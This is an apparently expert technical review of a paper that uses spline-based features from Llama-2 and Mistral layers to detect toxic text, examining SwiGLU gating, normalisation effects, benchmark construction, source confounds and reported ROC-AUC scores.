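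The design comes from Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, who tried several gated layers in place of the usual MLP block. SwiGLU, the version with SiLU, has since become standard. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use it. Written gate by gate, the layer is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_k d_k\;\mathrm{SiLU}(w_k\cdot x)\,(v_k\cdot x)$$

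Here $w_k$ is the gate's row in `gate_proj`, $v_k$ is its row in `up_proj` and $d_k$ is its column in `down_proj`. The gate's value is $v_k \cdot x$. Each term is a product of two functions of $x$.

Replacing SiLU with ReLU gives a layer that Shazeer calls ReGLU. Within a region, each open gate contributes $d_k\,(w_k\cdot x)(v_k\cdot x)$, which is quadratic because it multiplies two linear functions of $x$, and the closed gates contribute nothing. With a single input coordinate, a gate weight of 1, a value weight of 2 and an output weight of 1, the output is $2x^2$ for positive $x$ and 0 for negative $x$. Doubling the input from 1 to 2 raises the output from 2 to 8, whereas a layer that applied one fixed matrix with no constant would double it.

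Balestriero and colleagues call SiLU, which multiplies $u$ by its own sigmoid, the "sigmoid gated linear unit". A gated linear unit in Shazeer's sense is a whole layer that multiplies the activated gate by a different linear function. The argument from *From Hard to Soft* covers the SiLU function but not this kind of layer. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026), which deals with recovering the weights of such blocks, similarly notes that the SwiGLU and GeGLU layers of Qwen3 and Gemma contain a two-branch product that is absent from the simpler layers analysed in earlier work.

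The product also makes the smoothness error larger. SiLU and ReLU never differ by more than about 0.28, but the layer multiplies that difference by the gate's value, which has no fixed limit. In the one-coordinate example:

| $x$ | ReGLU output | SwiGLU output |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 0.854 |
| −2 | 0 | 0.954 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.538 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.462 |
| 2 | 8 | 7.046 |
| 3 | 18 | 17.146 |

The largest gap is about 0.97, at $|x| \approx 2.2$. A "closed" SwiGLU gate can therefore noticeably affect the output, but the features count that effect as zero.

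ReLU, ReGLU and SwiGLU layers with the same gate matrix have the same hyperplanes $w_k \cdot x = 0$, sign patterns, share of open gates and boundary distances. In a ReGLU layer, the sign pattern determines the formula on each region, but the formula is quadratic, so the layer is still a spline in the broad sense. In a SwiGLU layer, the sign pattern only indicates roughly which terms are large.

The boundaries also differ between ReLU and ReGLU layers. When a token crosses the hyperplane of gate $k$ in a ReLU layer, the slope of the gate's output jumps by $w_k$, wherever the token crosses. In a ReGLU layer the slope jumps by $(v_k\cdot x)\,w_k$, so the change is small if the gate's value $v_k\cdot x$ is close to zero and large if the value is large. In the one-coordinate example the value is zero at the boundary, so the two pieces meet with the same slope. The features are computed only from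 `gate_proj`, so they measure the distance to the nearest hyperplane but not how much the layer's slope changes there.

### What training losses show about gates

Shazeer compared several of these layers by training encoder-decoder transformers to fill in missing stretches of text, with the same number of parameters and amount of computation for each design. The results below are the held-out loss (log-perplexity) after 524,288 training steps, where lower is better.

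| Layer | Output of one gate | On one region | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $\max(0, w\cdot x)$ | affine | 1.677 |
| Swish (SiLU) | $\mathrm{SiLU}(w\cdot x)$ | curved | 1.683 |
| Bilinear | $(w\cdot x)(v\cdot x)$ | quadratic, with no switching | 1.648 |
| ReGLU | $\max(0, w\cdot x)(v\cdot x)$ | quadratic | 1.645 |
| SwiGLU | $\mathrm{SiLU}(w\cdot x)(v\cdot x)$ | curved | 1.636 |

Multiplying by a second projection clearly helped, but the shape of the gate made little difference. SwiGLU beat ReGLU by 0.009, about the same as the variation Shazeer measured between repeated SwiGLU runs with shorter training (0.010). The bilinear layer, which has no activation function and therefore no switching, came within 0.003 of ReGLU.

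*Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) reports a similar pattern for a six-layer transformer with about 30 million parameters, trained on simple stories. After the same number of passes through the data, the losses were 1.337 for bilinear, 1.332 for ReGLU and 1.321 for SwiGLU. SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6% less training. With equal computing time, the three losses were nearly equal, at 1.337, 1.337 and 1.336.

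These results don't measure how closely a trained SwiGLU layer resembles a ReGLU layer, because each model learned its weights with its own activation function. Training with hard gates may have led to a different solution. To test the resemblance, one would have to replace the activation function in a trained Llama model with ReLU and measure how much its predictions get worse.

The two experiments weaken the idea that the number of regions measures what a layer can express. Balestriero and colleagues interpret their theorem on attention and region counts this way. A bilinear layer has a single region by that measure, but in both experiments it performed nearly as well as layers with a huge number of regions.

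### Skip connections and normalisation

The appendix of the toxicity paper argues that skip connections and normalisation leave the partition into regions unchanged. This is correct for skip connections. Adding $u$ to a ReLU gives $\max(0,u)+u = \max(u, 2u)$, which still switches at zero. In a whole layer, the skip connection adds the identity matrix to every region's matrix, so regions with different matrices still have different ones, and the boundaries don't move. A skip connection is just as harmless in a SwiGLU layer, because it only adds a linear term.

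Normalisation is more complicated. Balestriero and colleagues state that it does not change the number of regions, whether two inputs share a region, or which region an input belongs to.

All three hold for the division in Llama's normalisation step, RMSNorm, but the learned factors (gains) that follow it can still move a token across a hyperplane. Take a gate with the row (1, −1) and the tokens (3, 2) and (3, 1). The pre-activations are 1 and 2, so the gate is open for both tokens. With gains of 0.5 and 1, the tokens become (1.5, 2) and (1.5, 1) before the division, which doesn't affect signs. The pre-activations are now −0.5 and 0.5, so the gate is closed for the first token and open for the second. The gains have moved the first token to a different region, and the two tokens no longer share one.

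In general, a gate whose row is $w_k$ after normalisation has row $g \odot w_k$ before normalisation, where $g$ is the vector of gains and $\odot$ is entrywise multiplication. If no gain is zero, this is an invertible stretching of the space, so the number of regions stays the same. This is the only one of the three statements that holds for RMSNorm with learned gains, though the other two hold if all gains are equal.

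Many older GELU models use the original LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the coordinates and adds learned constants afterwards. The boundaries are then generally curved in the space before normalisation, because they depend on how the added constant compares with a quantity divided by the vector's standard deviation.

Normalisation can also preserve the partition without preserving the affine formula on each region. Consider a ReLU gate with the row (1, 0) behind a plain RMSNorm without gains. The token (3, 4) has a root mean square of 3.54, so the gate outputs 0.85. The token (6, 8) also gives 0.85, because the normalisation removes the vector's length. A function that is affine on a cone and constant along every ray from the origin must be constant on the whole cone, but the token (4, 3), which is in the same region, gives 1.13. So even a ReLU layer is not affine on its regions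 as a function of the residual stream when it follows a normalisation step. The proof in the appendix shows at most that the regions are the same, and doesn't cover the map on each region.

The code reads the vector after normalisation, so the feature values are unaffected. But the regions they describe are in the MLP's input space, and don't carry over unchanged to the residual stream.

### Other ways to handle smooth gates

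Black and colleagues considered smooth activations in 2022. Following *From Hard to Soft*, they state that GELU and swish need a probabilistic spline code instead of a list of ones and zeros, and that the layer's map at a point then interpolates between all the region maps. They call the result "soft" polytopes.

GPT-2 small uses GELU without a second projection, but Black and colleagues still used hard codes in their experiments on it. They recorded which pre-activations were above zero for each token, in one layer or several, and grouped tokens whose codes differed in few gates. Some of the groups had a recognisable meaning, such as decimal points in numbers, expressions for spans of time, and, in an early layer, "http" together with "https". They found it mildly surprising that this worked after they had discarded the size of every activation. They attribute it to the long list of signs,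 which confines the vector to a small part of the space and so still contains much of the information about size.

This is useful evidence that sign patterns carry meaning in a smooth network, even though they don't identify an affine map there. It supports spline features only loosely, because the groups in GPT-2 depend on which gates are open, while the features record only how many are open. The published groups are also selected examples, with no score for how often a group is meaningful.

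Another approach gives up regions and looks for a linear map that is exact at a single input. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, does this by freezing the nonlinear parts of the model at the values they take for a given text. In a SwiGLU layer he holds the activated gate values fixed and lets only the second projection vary:

$$\mathrm{MLP}_{x^*}(x) = \sum_k d_k\,\mathrm{SiLU}(w_k\cdot x^*)\,(v_k\cdot x)$$

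This is linear in $x$, and at $x = x^*$ it equals the layer's true output. Freezing the attention weights and the divisor in each normalisation step in the same way makes the whole model linear for that text. Golden applied the method to models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and other families, with up to 70 billion parameters. The reconstructed output had a relative error of about $10^{-6}$ in 32-bit arithmetic and $10^{-3}$ in 16-bit arithmetic.

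This accuracy holds only at the text itself. In the one-coordinate SwiGLU example, freezing the gate at $x^* = 1$ gives the map $1.462\,x$, which is exact at 1. At $x = 2$ the map gives 2.92, but the layer's true output is 7.05. Golden says the model's function is "not piecewise linear" and that the matrices can be extremely different a short distance away. "Locally linear" in his title therefore means linear at a point, which is much weaker than being affine on a region.

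The frozen map is also not unique. For a ReGLU unit whose gate is open at $x^*$, freezing the gate gives the linear function $(w_k\cdot x^*)(v_k\cdot x)$, and freezing the value gives $(v_k\cdot x^*)(w_k\cdot x)$. Both are exact at $x^*$ but generally disagree at nearby points. The unit's gradient at $x^*$ is the sum of their gradients, so neither function alone gives the unit's sensitivity to small changes in $x$.

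Unlike the spline features, Golden's matrices use both projections and the strength of every gate. Their main directions are often readable. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", directions from the later layers translate into words such as "bridge", "highway" and "Golden". However, they require a separate matrix for every token of every text. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, each matrix has 3,072 rows and columns, or about 9.4 million entries, while the spline features use seven numbers per layer.

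## How well did the features detect toxic text in the published tests?

On the paper's own test set, a logistic regression on the seven spline features per layer separated toxic from harmless text with an ROC-AUC of 99.18%. The best of six existing toxicity classifiers reached 82.08% on the same texts. On comments from the Jigsaw challenge, the spline features scored between about 92% and 99.9%, depending on the classifier. They scored clearly lower when the classifier was trained on only a small part of the labels.

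These results date from 2023 and 2024, and the language models tested are from 2023. Most of the scores come from Mistral-7B and the chat version of Llama-2-7B, which Meta had further trained on human preference ratings (a procedure called RLHF). Balestriero and colleagues included Mistral-7B, which had not gone through RLHF, to rule out the possibility that the features only pick up traces of that training. The two models scored within about a point of each other in the main tests, which is good evidence that RLHF isn't what makes the features work.

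### What Omni-Toxic contains

The main test uses Omni-Toxic, a mixed collection that Balestriero and colleagues built to resemble real use more closely than a set of short comments does. In real use, a hateful sentence may sit in the middle of a long, otherwise ordinary document.

| Texts | Label | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 documents | harmless | a sample from the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of code, legal texts, scientific abstracts and much else |
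| 15,000 questions | harmless | general knowledge questions from the Dolly data set |
| Jigsaw comments | toxic | Wikipedia comments that raters placed in at least one of the six toxic categories |
| 20,000 altered documents | toxic | the same Pile documents, each with one toxic sentence added at a random position |

The added sentences come from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated hate speech from 2022. Much of it is implicit: it demeans a group without slurs or swearing, so a list of forbidden words would miss it.

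Each Pile document therefore appears twice, once unchanged and once with one sentence added, so the type of document doesn't help tell the two versions apart. It could help identify the toxic Jigsaw comments, because the main test contains no harmless comments from that source. The paper's description of the data lists clean Jigsaw comments among the harmless texts, but according to its appendix, the main scores leave them out. The scores are lower when they are included.

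The 1,024-token limit also matters for the altered documents. If the documents were truncated after the toxic sentence was inserted, that sentence could fall beyond the limit in a long legal document, and the original and altered versions would have the same features.

### Scores on Omni-Toxic

Balestriero and colleagues scored every classifier on the same test texts and averaged the scores over five random seeds. Of their own two classifiers, the random forest on the first three layers takes much less computation than the logistic regression on all 224 features, because the language model can stop after three of its 32 layers.

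The comparison used six toxicity classifiers from Hugging Face's model library, all small language models already trained to recognise toxic text. BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, which appear in the table, are models from 2018 and 2019 that were common starting points for such classifiers.

| Classifier | Basis | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, all layers | logistic regression on 224 spline features | 99.18% |
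| Mistral-7B, all layers | logistic regression on 224 spline features | 98.45% |
| Llama-2-7B, first three layers | random forest on 21 spline features | 94.68% |
| Mistral-7B, first three layers | random forest on 21 spline features | 93.73% |
| s-nlp | RoBERTa, trained on about 2 million examples from three Jigsaw data sets | 82.08% |
| ToxRoberta | RoBERTa, trained to find implicit hate speech | 79.87% |
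| citizenlab | multilingual DistilBERT, trained on Jigsaw comments | 78.38% |
| martin-ha | DistilBERT, trained on toxic comments | 73.57% |
| nicholasKluge | RoBERTa, trained to score the toxicity of a sentence | 73.48% |
| unitary | BERT, trained on three Jigsaw challenges | 65.20% |

The best spline classifier ranks a random harmless text as more toxic than a random toxic text about once in 122 pairs, compared with more than once in six for s-nlp.

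The paper gives the three-layer Llama classifier's score as 95.68% in the text but 94.68% in the table. The table is almost certainly right, because the paper also states that this classifier beats the best existing one, which scored 82.08%, by 12.6 points.

Popularity did not predict performance on this test. The martin-ha model had 1.2 million downloads a month, by far the most of the six, but came fourth. ToxRoberta scored below 80%, even though it comes from the same work as the ToxiGen sentences hidden in the documents. Training data may explain part of the gap between these six models and the spline classifiers, which had trained on texts from the same mixture as the test. The six had trained on other collections, mostly of short comments.

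The three-layer version leaves out 29 layers and also switches to a random forest classifier, so some of the 4.5-point difference between the two versions could come from the classifier. A logistic regression on the same 21 features would separate the two effects.

Balestriero and colleagues also examined the features without training a classifier. They projected the 224 numbers onto a plane with t-SNE, which tries to keep texts with similar features close together, and coloured each point by its label. Toxic and harmless texts formed visibly different groups. Since t-SNE doesn't use the labels, this separation can't come from a classifier overfitting. It shows only that the two classes differ in some way that affects the features, which could be toxicity or something that goes along with it.

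### Jigsaw comments by type of toxicity

The second test uses only the Wikipedia comments from the Jigsaw challenge, a public Kaggle competition. Each comment can have several of the six labels, so the task is six yes-or-no questions. The overall score is the average of the ROC-AUCs for the six questions.

The paper reports scores of 99.88% and 99.86% for gradient-boosted trees on the spline features. The best entry on the competition's leaderboard scored 98.85%. At the higher of the two scores, the trees put about one in 830 pairs of toxic and non-toxic texts in the wrong order, compared with one in 87 for the leading entry.

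Logistic regression does much worse on the same comments. The next table gives its average scores over three random splits of the data, using all, 10% and 2% of the training labels.

| Category | Llama-2-7B, all | 10% | 2% | Mistral-7B, all | 10% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| toxic | 88.49 | 87.32 | 81.82 | 89.28 | 87.83 | 82.32 |
| severely toxic | 96.29 | 91.49 | 82.31 | 95.14 | 89.44 | 75.09 |
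| obscene | 91.02 | 89.38 | 83.18 | 90.46 | 88.75 | 82.17 |
| threat | 91.87 | 75.81 | 65.53 | 92.31 | 76.03 | 54.99 |
| insult | 90.79 | 88.95 | 81.63 | 90.88 | 88.90 | 80.34 |
| identity hate | 91.20 | 84.85 | 71.24 | 92.50 | 85.59 | 69.32 |
| average | 91.61 | 86.30 | 77.62 | 91.76 | 86.09 | 74.04 |

With all labels, severe toxicity is the easiest category for both models to detect. A score of 96.29% means that about one pair in 27 is ordered wrongly, so Balestriero and colleagues are generous in describing this category as almost perfectly detected. The broad "toxic" category is the hardest, perhaps because it includes mild rudeness as well as outright abuse.

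*Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation* states in its abstract that the features can be used to identify various types of toxicity. The strength of the support for that claim depends a lot on the classifier. Between scores of 91.61% and 99.88%, the share of wrongly ordered pairs drops by a factor of about 70. Trees have the advantages over logistic regression explained earlier, but logistic regression beat the random forest for nearly every source in the test of identifying a text's source. A separate replication on the Jigsaw data would be needed to know how much of the improvement comes from the trees.

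Balestriero and colleagues use the classifier's mistakes to question the Jigsaw labels. They looked at comments that the raters had marked as clean but the classifier called toxic, and they print five as clear cases of mislabelling. Three contain obscenities or slurs, and those are hard to dispute. The fourth is "Duke won the championship. Keep crying, hater." The fifth only asks a fellow editor what is wrong with him, and reasonable raters could well call it clean. The examples show that some labels are wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how many, because the paper picked them by hand from the disagreements.

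### When most labels are missing

Balestriero and colleagues point out that people have to label toxic text by hand, that views of what counts as toxic change over time, and that collections of toxic text come mostly from loosely moderated places. A detector that needs only a few hundred labels would be easier to update. To test detection with few labels, the team hid most of the labels in the training data but kept the texts.

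The classifier still uses the unlabelled texts through self-training, adding its own confident predictions to the training set. The paper uses scikit-learn's version, which accepts predictions with a probability above 75% by default and repeats until no new text passes that threshold or it reaches a fixed number of rounds. Mistakes in one round become training labels for the next, so self-training works best when the first classifier is already fairly accurate.

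On the Jigsaw comments, the Llama-2-7B average is 77.62% with 2% of the labels, 82.71% with 5%, 86.30% with 10% and 91.61% with all of them. The Mistral-7B average rises similarly, from 74.04% with 2% of the labels to 81.37% with 5% and 86.09% with 10%.

The categories differ widely, which the averages don't show. Removing 90% of the labels lowers the score for the "toxic" category by only about one point, so more labels would hardly improve a linear classifier on these features. The score for threats falls by 16 points. Threats are the rarest of the six categories, at roughly one comment in 300, so 2% of the labels include only a handful of them. Self-training probably can't help much, because nearly every confident prediction will be that a comment is *not* a threat. With 2% of the labels, the score for threats on Mistral-7B is 54.99%, barely better than guessing.

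The method therefore needs fewer labeled examples for common kinds of abuse, but it needs as many as are available for the rare kinds, which are often the ones moderators most want to catch.

### Identifying the source of a text

A separate experiment uses the features to identify a text's source instead of its toxicity. Five of the seven sources are parts of the Pile: code from GitHub, mathematical expressions, legal documents, abstracts of biomedical papers, and patents. The other two are the Dolly questions and the clean Jigsaw comments. Of the 223,494 texts, 201,081 (90%) are Jigsaw comments and only 211 are mathematical.

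Because of this imbalance, the paper reports ROC-AUC instead of accuracy. A program that always answered "Jigsaw" would be right 90% of the time but have an ROC-AUC of 50%.

With all training labels, the average scores over the seven sources are above 98%. The table gives logistic regression scores for four of the sources, with all the labels and with 1% of them.

| Source | Labelled texts in the 1% run | Llama-2-7B, all labels | Llama-2-7B, 1% | Mistral-7B, all labels | Mistral-7B, 1% |
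|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | 100.00% | 99.31% | 100.00% | 99.97% |
| GitHub code | 15 | 99.76% | 98.60% | 99.76% | 98.09% |
| Dolly questions | 105 | 99.63% | 98.18% | 99.14% | 94.45% |
| Clean Jigsaw comments | 1,407 | 99.33% | 96.11% | 98.68% | 89.87% |

A single labelled example was enough to recognise mathematical texts nearly without error, though the test set contains only 63 of them. The 1% run used 1,564 labelled texts in total, with another 154,881 available for self-training, so it was not short of data overall.

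Scores for the clean Jigsaw comments fall the most when labels are missing, even though this class has by far the most labelled examples. The cause is probably the shortage of labelled texts from the other classes. At 1%, the classifier has only 157 such texts to contrast with Jigsaw comments, and 105 of them are Dolly questions. Jigsaw comments and Dolly questions are both everyday English, while code and mathematics look like nothing else in the set. Patents, with nine labelled examples, also suffered on Mistral-7B, where the score fell from 99.79% to 94.83%.

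The random forest was slightly worse than logistic regression with all labels. For the clean Jigsaw comments, it scored 97.63% with Llama-2-7B and 94.62% with Mistral-7B, while logistic regression scored 99.33% and 98.68%.

These results fit the paper's view that the features suit coarse tasks, since telling code from legal prose is a very coarse task. Because the features do this so easily, a classifier using them could also score well on a toxicity test by recognizing where texts come from rather than whether they are toxic. This could happen in any test whose toxic and harmless texts come from different sources.

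### Which features and layers matter

Balestriero and colleagues also ran an ablation, measuring how the classifier performs with only some of the features. They did this for the seven-source task but not for toxicity, using both language models and both logistic regression and random forests.

A classifier that uses only one of the seven features has at most 32 numbers to work with for the 7-billion-parameter models, one per layer. Balestriero and colleagues report that each feature could solve the task alone, though feature 5, the minimum boundary distance, did slightly worse than the others. For mathematical texts, any feature from any single layer was enough, which they attribute to the kind of tokens in such texts.

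For the other sources, combining the features of the first few layers gave nearly perfect scores. The researchers conclude that a fast detector doesn't need to run the whole language model.

The ablation supports that conclusion for source identification, but it's a poor way to rank the features. Each feature alone scores close to 100%, so the experiment can't show whether seven features are better than two. The ablation would be more useful on the rarer Jigsaw categories, where the linear scores leave room for improvement.

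Feature 3 should be the maximum share of open gates, but one version of the published code listing computes it with the same minimum function as feature 2. This looks like a typo. If the experiments ran the code as printed, though, the classifier had only six different features per layer, and the ablation for feature 3 repeated the one for feature 2.

Later work gives some indirect support for averaging over a whole layer. On the Jigsaw comments and the ToxiCN data set, *Redefining Experts* (2025) found that signals combined across a layer indicate toxicity more reliably than single neurons do. It didn't test spline features, and its aim was to make models produce less toxic text.

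The only published evidence on layers for toxicity detection is the three-layer random forest, which scored 94.68% and 93.73% on Omni-Toxic. No one has published a feature ablation for this task, so it is unknown whether the classifier relies on the share of open gates, the boundary distance, or both.

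## Do the scores reflect toxicity, or the source and wording of the text?

The scores reflect more than the source of a text, but the published tests don't show that they reflect toxicity. The toxic and harmless texts in Omni-Toxic partly come from different places, so a classifier can do well by recognising the source (the source confound). By a rough calculation, a classifier that recognised sources perfectly and used nothing else would reach an ROC-AUC of about 86%. The best spline classifier scored 99.18%, so it must also respond to the toxic sentences hidden in ordinary documents. It may respond to their toxicity, or it may respond to any sentence that doesn't belong in the document.

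Balestriero and colleagues themselves point out that a detector trained on labelled texts depends heavily on where the labels came from. They make this criticism of fine-tuned language models, but it applies just as much to a small classifier trained on spline features, which also learns from labelled texts.

### What recognising the source is worth

Classifiers using the seven features per layer can identify which of seven collections a text came from, with average scores above 98%. The same collections supply texts for Omni-Toxic. In the main test, the source gives away the label of many texts:

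| Source | Harmless texts | Toxic texts | Label, given the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw comments | 0 | about 20,000 | always toxic |
| Pile documents | 20,000 | 20,000 | even odds |
| Dolly questions | 15,000 | 0 | always harmless |

The paper doesn't give the number of toxic comments. The 20,000 here is an assumption, close to the number in the public Jigsaw data.

A classifier that recognises only these three sources could reach a ROC-AUC of 85.7%. Its best strategy is to rank comments highest, documents next and questions lowest. This puts every toxic comment above every harmless text, and every altered document above every question. The classifier can't separate altered documents from unaltered ones, so those pairs are ties and count as half right. They make up 1/2 × 20/35 = 2/7 of all pairs of a toxic and a harmless text, which gives 1 − 1/7 ≈ 85.7%.

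The best of the six existing toxicity classifiers scored 82.08% on this test. If a classifier trained on the same mixture of sources beat that score by a few points, the improvement would therefore not be evidence that it detects toxicity.

However, the spline classifier beat it by 17 points. Its score of 99.18% means that it ranks 0.82% of pairs in the wrong order. If all of these errors fell among the 2/7 of pairs that compare documents with documents, the error rate there would be 2.9%. So the classifier ranks an altered document above an unaltered one at least 97% of the time. For the three-layer version, the same calculation gives at least 81%. Source can't explain this, because both kinds of document come from the Pile.

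### Adding harmless comments from the same source

A table in the paper's appendix gives results for a harder version of the test, which includes clean Jigsaw comments among the harmless texts. Recognising that a text comes from Jigsaw therefore no longer reveals its label.

| Training labels used | Logistic regression, Llama-2-7B | Logistic regression, Mistral-7B | Random forest, Llama-2-7B | Random forest, Mistral-7B |
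|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 89.80% | 88.14% | 89.15% | 87.76% |
| 20% | 89.35% | 87.22% | 78.94% | 73.77% |
| 10% | 88.83% | 86.58% | 76.40% | 70.57% |
| 5% | 87.82% | 85.15% | 71.50% | 67.96% |

With all the labels, the Llama-2-7B score falls from 99.18% to 89.80%, and the share of wrongly ordered pairs rises from one in 122 to about one in ten. Logistic regression loses only two points when 95% of the labels are missing, so more labels probably wouldn't help it much.

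According to this table's caption, the earlier toxicity evaluations omitted the clean comments, although the paper's description of Omni-Toxic includes them. The caption refers to a figure that now contains only a t-SNE plot, according to the figure's own caption, and the paper gives no count of test texts that would show whether the clean comments were included. The calculations above follow the appendix.

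Balestriero and colleagues also repeat their t-SNE plot with the clean comments included, and find it much less informative about toxicity. They attribute this to the large amount of mislabelling in Jigsaw. If many comments labelled clean are toxic, a good detector would rank them high and score lower than it should.

Mislabelling can't plausibly explain the whole drop in the scores. A mislabelled comment would be ranked wrongly against about half of the toxic texts. If the test included all 201,081 clean comments from the source-identification data, about 22% of them would have to be toxic for mislabelling alone to lower the score from 99.18% to 89.80%. That is some 45,000 comments, around twice as many as the raters marked as toxic. If the test included fewer clean comments, the share would have to be even higher.

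A simpler explanation is that rude and polite Wikipedia comments are hard to separate using these features. On the Jigsaw data alone, logistic regression scored 88.49% for the broad "toxic" category, close to its score here. Under the same assumptions as before, a classifier that perfectly recognized the source of each text, and used nothing else, would score about 72% on the harder test. The features therefore contain information about toxic comments, but much less than the headline score suggests.

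### What an inserted sentence does to the features

The comparison of altered and unaltered documents is the strongest evidence in the main test because it holds the source constant. But the altered documents differ from the originals in two ways, since the added sentence is toxic and was also inserted at random.

Take a document of 1,000 tokens that open 40% of a layer's gates on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Now insert a 20-token sentence whose tokens open 45% on average, with the same spread. If the shares roughly follow a bell curve, the first four features change as follows:

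| Feature | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| mean share | 40.0% | 40.1% |
| minimum share | about 33.5% | about 33.5% |
| maximum share | about 46.5% | about 48.7% |
| standard deviation | 2.00 points | 2.12 points |

The mean hardly changes, but the maximum and the standard deviation change noticeably. If the inserted tokens opened fewer gates than the rest, the minimum would change instead of the maximum. With 32 layers, there are many chances for such a difference to appear. A sentence about gardening would have the same effect if its tokens opened 45% of the gates.

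An inserted sentence is easy to spot in many Pile documents. Of the 20,000 documents that the paper sampled for its source test, 7,402 were code, mathematics, legal documents, biomedical abstracts or patents. A machine-written remark about a social group differs from these in vocabulary and style, whether or not it is hateful. The paper also doesn't specify whether the random insertion point always falls between two sentences. If it can fall in the middle of a line of code, the break could affect the features.

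The right control is to insert a harmless sentence from ToxiGen, which also contains harmless statements about the same social groups, generated by the same kind of language model. An experimenter could keep one version of each document unchanged, insert a harmless sentence in a second, and insert a toxic sentence at the same place in a third. The test would then be to distinguish the documents with harmless insertions from those with toxic ones. An ROC-AUC near 50% would show that the features only detect that a sentence was inserted, while one near 97% would be strong evidence that they detect toxicity. A sentence from another Pile document would be a worse control, because it would differ from the toxic sentences in style as well as in toxicity.

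Balestriero and colleagues take the result on hidden sentences as evidence that even these coarse statistics can separate toxic from non-toxic data. Without the control, the result is equally good evidence that the statistics can separate edited documents from unedited ones.

### Open questions about the split and the token limits

The paper describes a random 70/30 split for the source test but doesn't state whether the toxicity test kept the two versions of each Pile document on the same side of its split. If a random 70/30 split treated them as separate texts, 42% of the documents would have one version in the training data and the other in the test data.

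This overlap may not inflate the scores as it usually would, because the two versions have opposite labels, so a classifier that memorised a training document would tend to get the other version wrong. A logistic regression with 225 parameters also has little capacity to memorise tens of thousands of texts. Keeping both versions in the same split would still be better practice, and would show how well the classifier handles documents it has not seen in any form.

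**Sentences beyond the 1,024-token limit.** Some altered documents may have lost their toxic sentence when the researchers cut the texts to length. Such documents would tie on average with the unaltered ones. Because only 0.82% of pairs are in the wrong order, at most about 6% of the altered documents can have lost their sentence. If the researchers had inserted the sentences at random positions before the cut, a document of 4,096 tokens would have lost its sentence three times in four. So unless long documents were rare in the sample, they probably inserted the sentences after the cut or within the first 1,024 tokens.

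**Input length limits.** The six existing classifiers build on BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, which normally accept at most 512 tokens at a time. The paper doesn't explain how it handled longer documents. If it cut them off at 512 tokens, a sentence inserted at a random place in a 1,024-token document would fall past the cutoff half the time. If all documents were that long, even a perfect toxicity detector with this cutoff could score at most 87.5% on Omni-Toxic. This maximum would be higher for shorter documents.

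The usual remedy is to split a long text into pieces, score each piece and keep the highest score. Fomin (2026) did this in *When Benchmarks Lie* with a 512-token detector of malicious prompts. To catch a single hateful sentence, the pieces could be much shorter, which would also help classifiers trained on short comments. Scoring texts this way might narrow the gap between the spline features and the existing classifiers, though by how much is unknown.

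### The near-perfect Jigsaw score

The paper reports very different scores for the same kind of comments. The results for Llama-2-7B differ in up to three ways:

| Average ROC-AUC | Classifier | Training labels | Test comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.88% | gradient-boosted trees | all | the competition's official test set |
| 91.61% | logistic regression | all | 30% of the official training set |
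| 86.30% | logistic regression | 10% | 30% of the official training set |

The last two rows differ only in the number of labels, so missing labels account for 5.3 points. The other 8.3 points could come from the trees, the test set or both. Training the trees on the same splits as the logistic regression would separate the two effects.

For the broad "toxic" category on Jigsaw, logistic regression scored 88.49%, while the gradient-boosted trees scored 99.99%. The use of trees probably doesn't explain the whole gap. In the harder version of Omni-Toxic, which contains many Jigsaw comments, a random forest scored 89.15%, slightly below logistic regression at 89.80%. A random forest can learn the same kinds of rules as boosted trees, though boosting is often somewhat more accurate.

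On the official test set, the boosted trees reached 100.0% for severe toxicity and identity hate, 99.99% for the toxic, obscene and insult categories, and 99.31% for threats. The winning team of the original competition scored a full point lower on average, although it combined several sets of pre-trained word vectors with recurrent neural networks and enlarged its training data by translating comments into French, German and Spanish and back.

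These scores are hard to reconcile with the label errors that Balestriero and colleagues describe. Suppose a detector ranks every comment correctly by its true toxicity, but some comments labelled clean are really toxic. The detector will rank each of these above about half of the comments labelled toxic, and each such pair counts as an error. It could then score 99.99% only if no more than about two in every 10,000 comments labelled clean were really toxic.

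A classifier could get around this limit by learning the raters' habits, such as consistently letting a certain kind of insult pass. But the five mislabelled comments that the paper prints don't seem to come from such habits. Three contain obscenities or slurs, which raters normally flag, so these look like slips. Raters would probably disagree about the other two, which are milder, and such disagreements would also keep any detector from reaching 99.99%. All five come from the official training set, so the test set could have cleaner labels, but the paper gives no evidence that it does.

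Scores like these can also arise when test comments leak into the training data. The paper gives no indication that this happened, but it reports no check that would rule it out. No other group appears to have published a replication of the toxicity tests. Until someone does, 91.61% is a safer estimate for Jigsaw than 99.88%.

### How similar classifiers do on unseen sources

The most direct test for a source confound is to leave one source out of the training data. Fomin did this for a related task, detecting malicious prompts, such as requests for harmful content or hidden instructions meant to take over an AI system. The benchmark had about 105,000 texts from 18 data sets, and 47% of the texts were malicious. Most of the classifiers were logistic regressions on the residual stream at the end of the user's message.

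In the usual kind of test, the training and test texts come from the same data sets. For the other kind, Fomin trained a classifier on all data sets but one, tested it on the missing one, and repeated this for each data set (after merging one set of only 114 texts into a much larger, similar one). The ROC-AUC fell for every model:

| Model | Same data sets in training and test | Data set left out of training |
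|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.6% | 91.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 99.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 99.8% | 84.5% |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 99.8% | 82.9% |

The effect on a single data set could be much larger. For example, a classifier whose training data included emails from the Enron corpus correctly classified 99.2% of new Enron emails. When the training data included no Enron emails, the figure fell to 82.6%, which means the classifier wrongly flagged about one harmless email in six.

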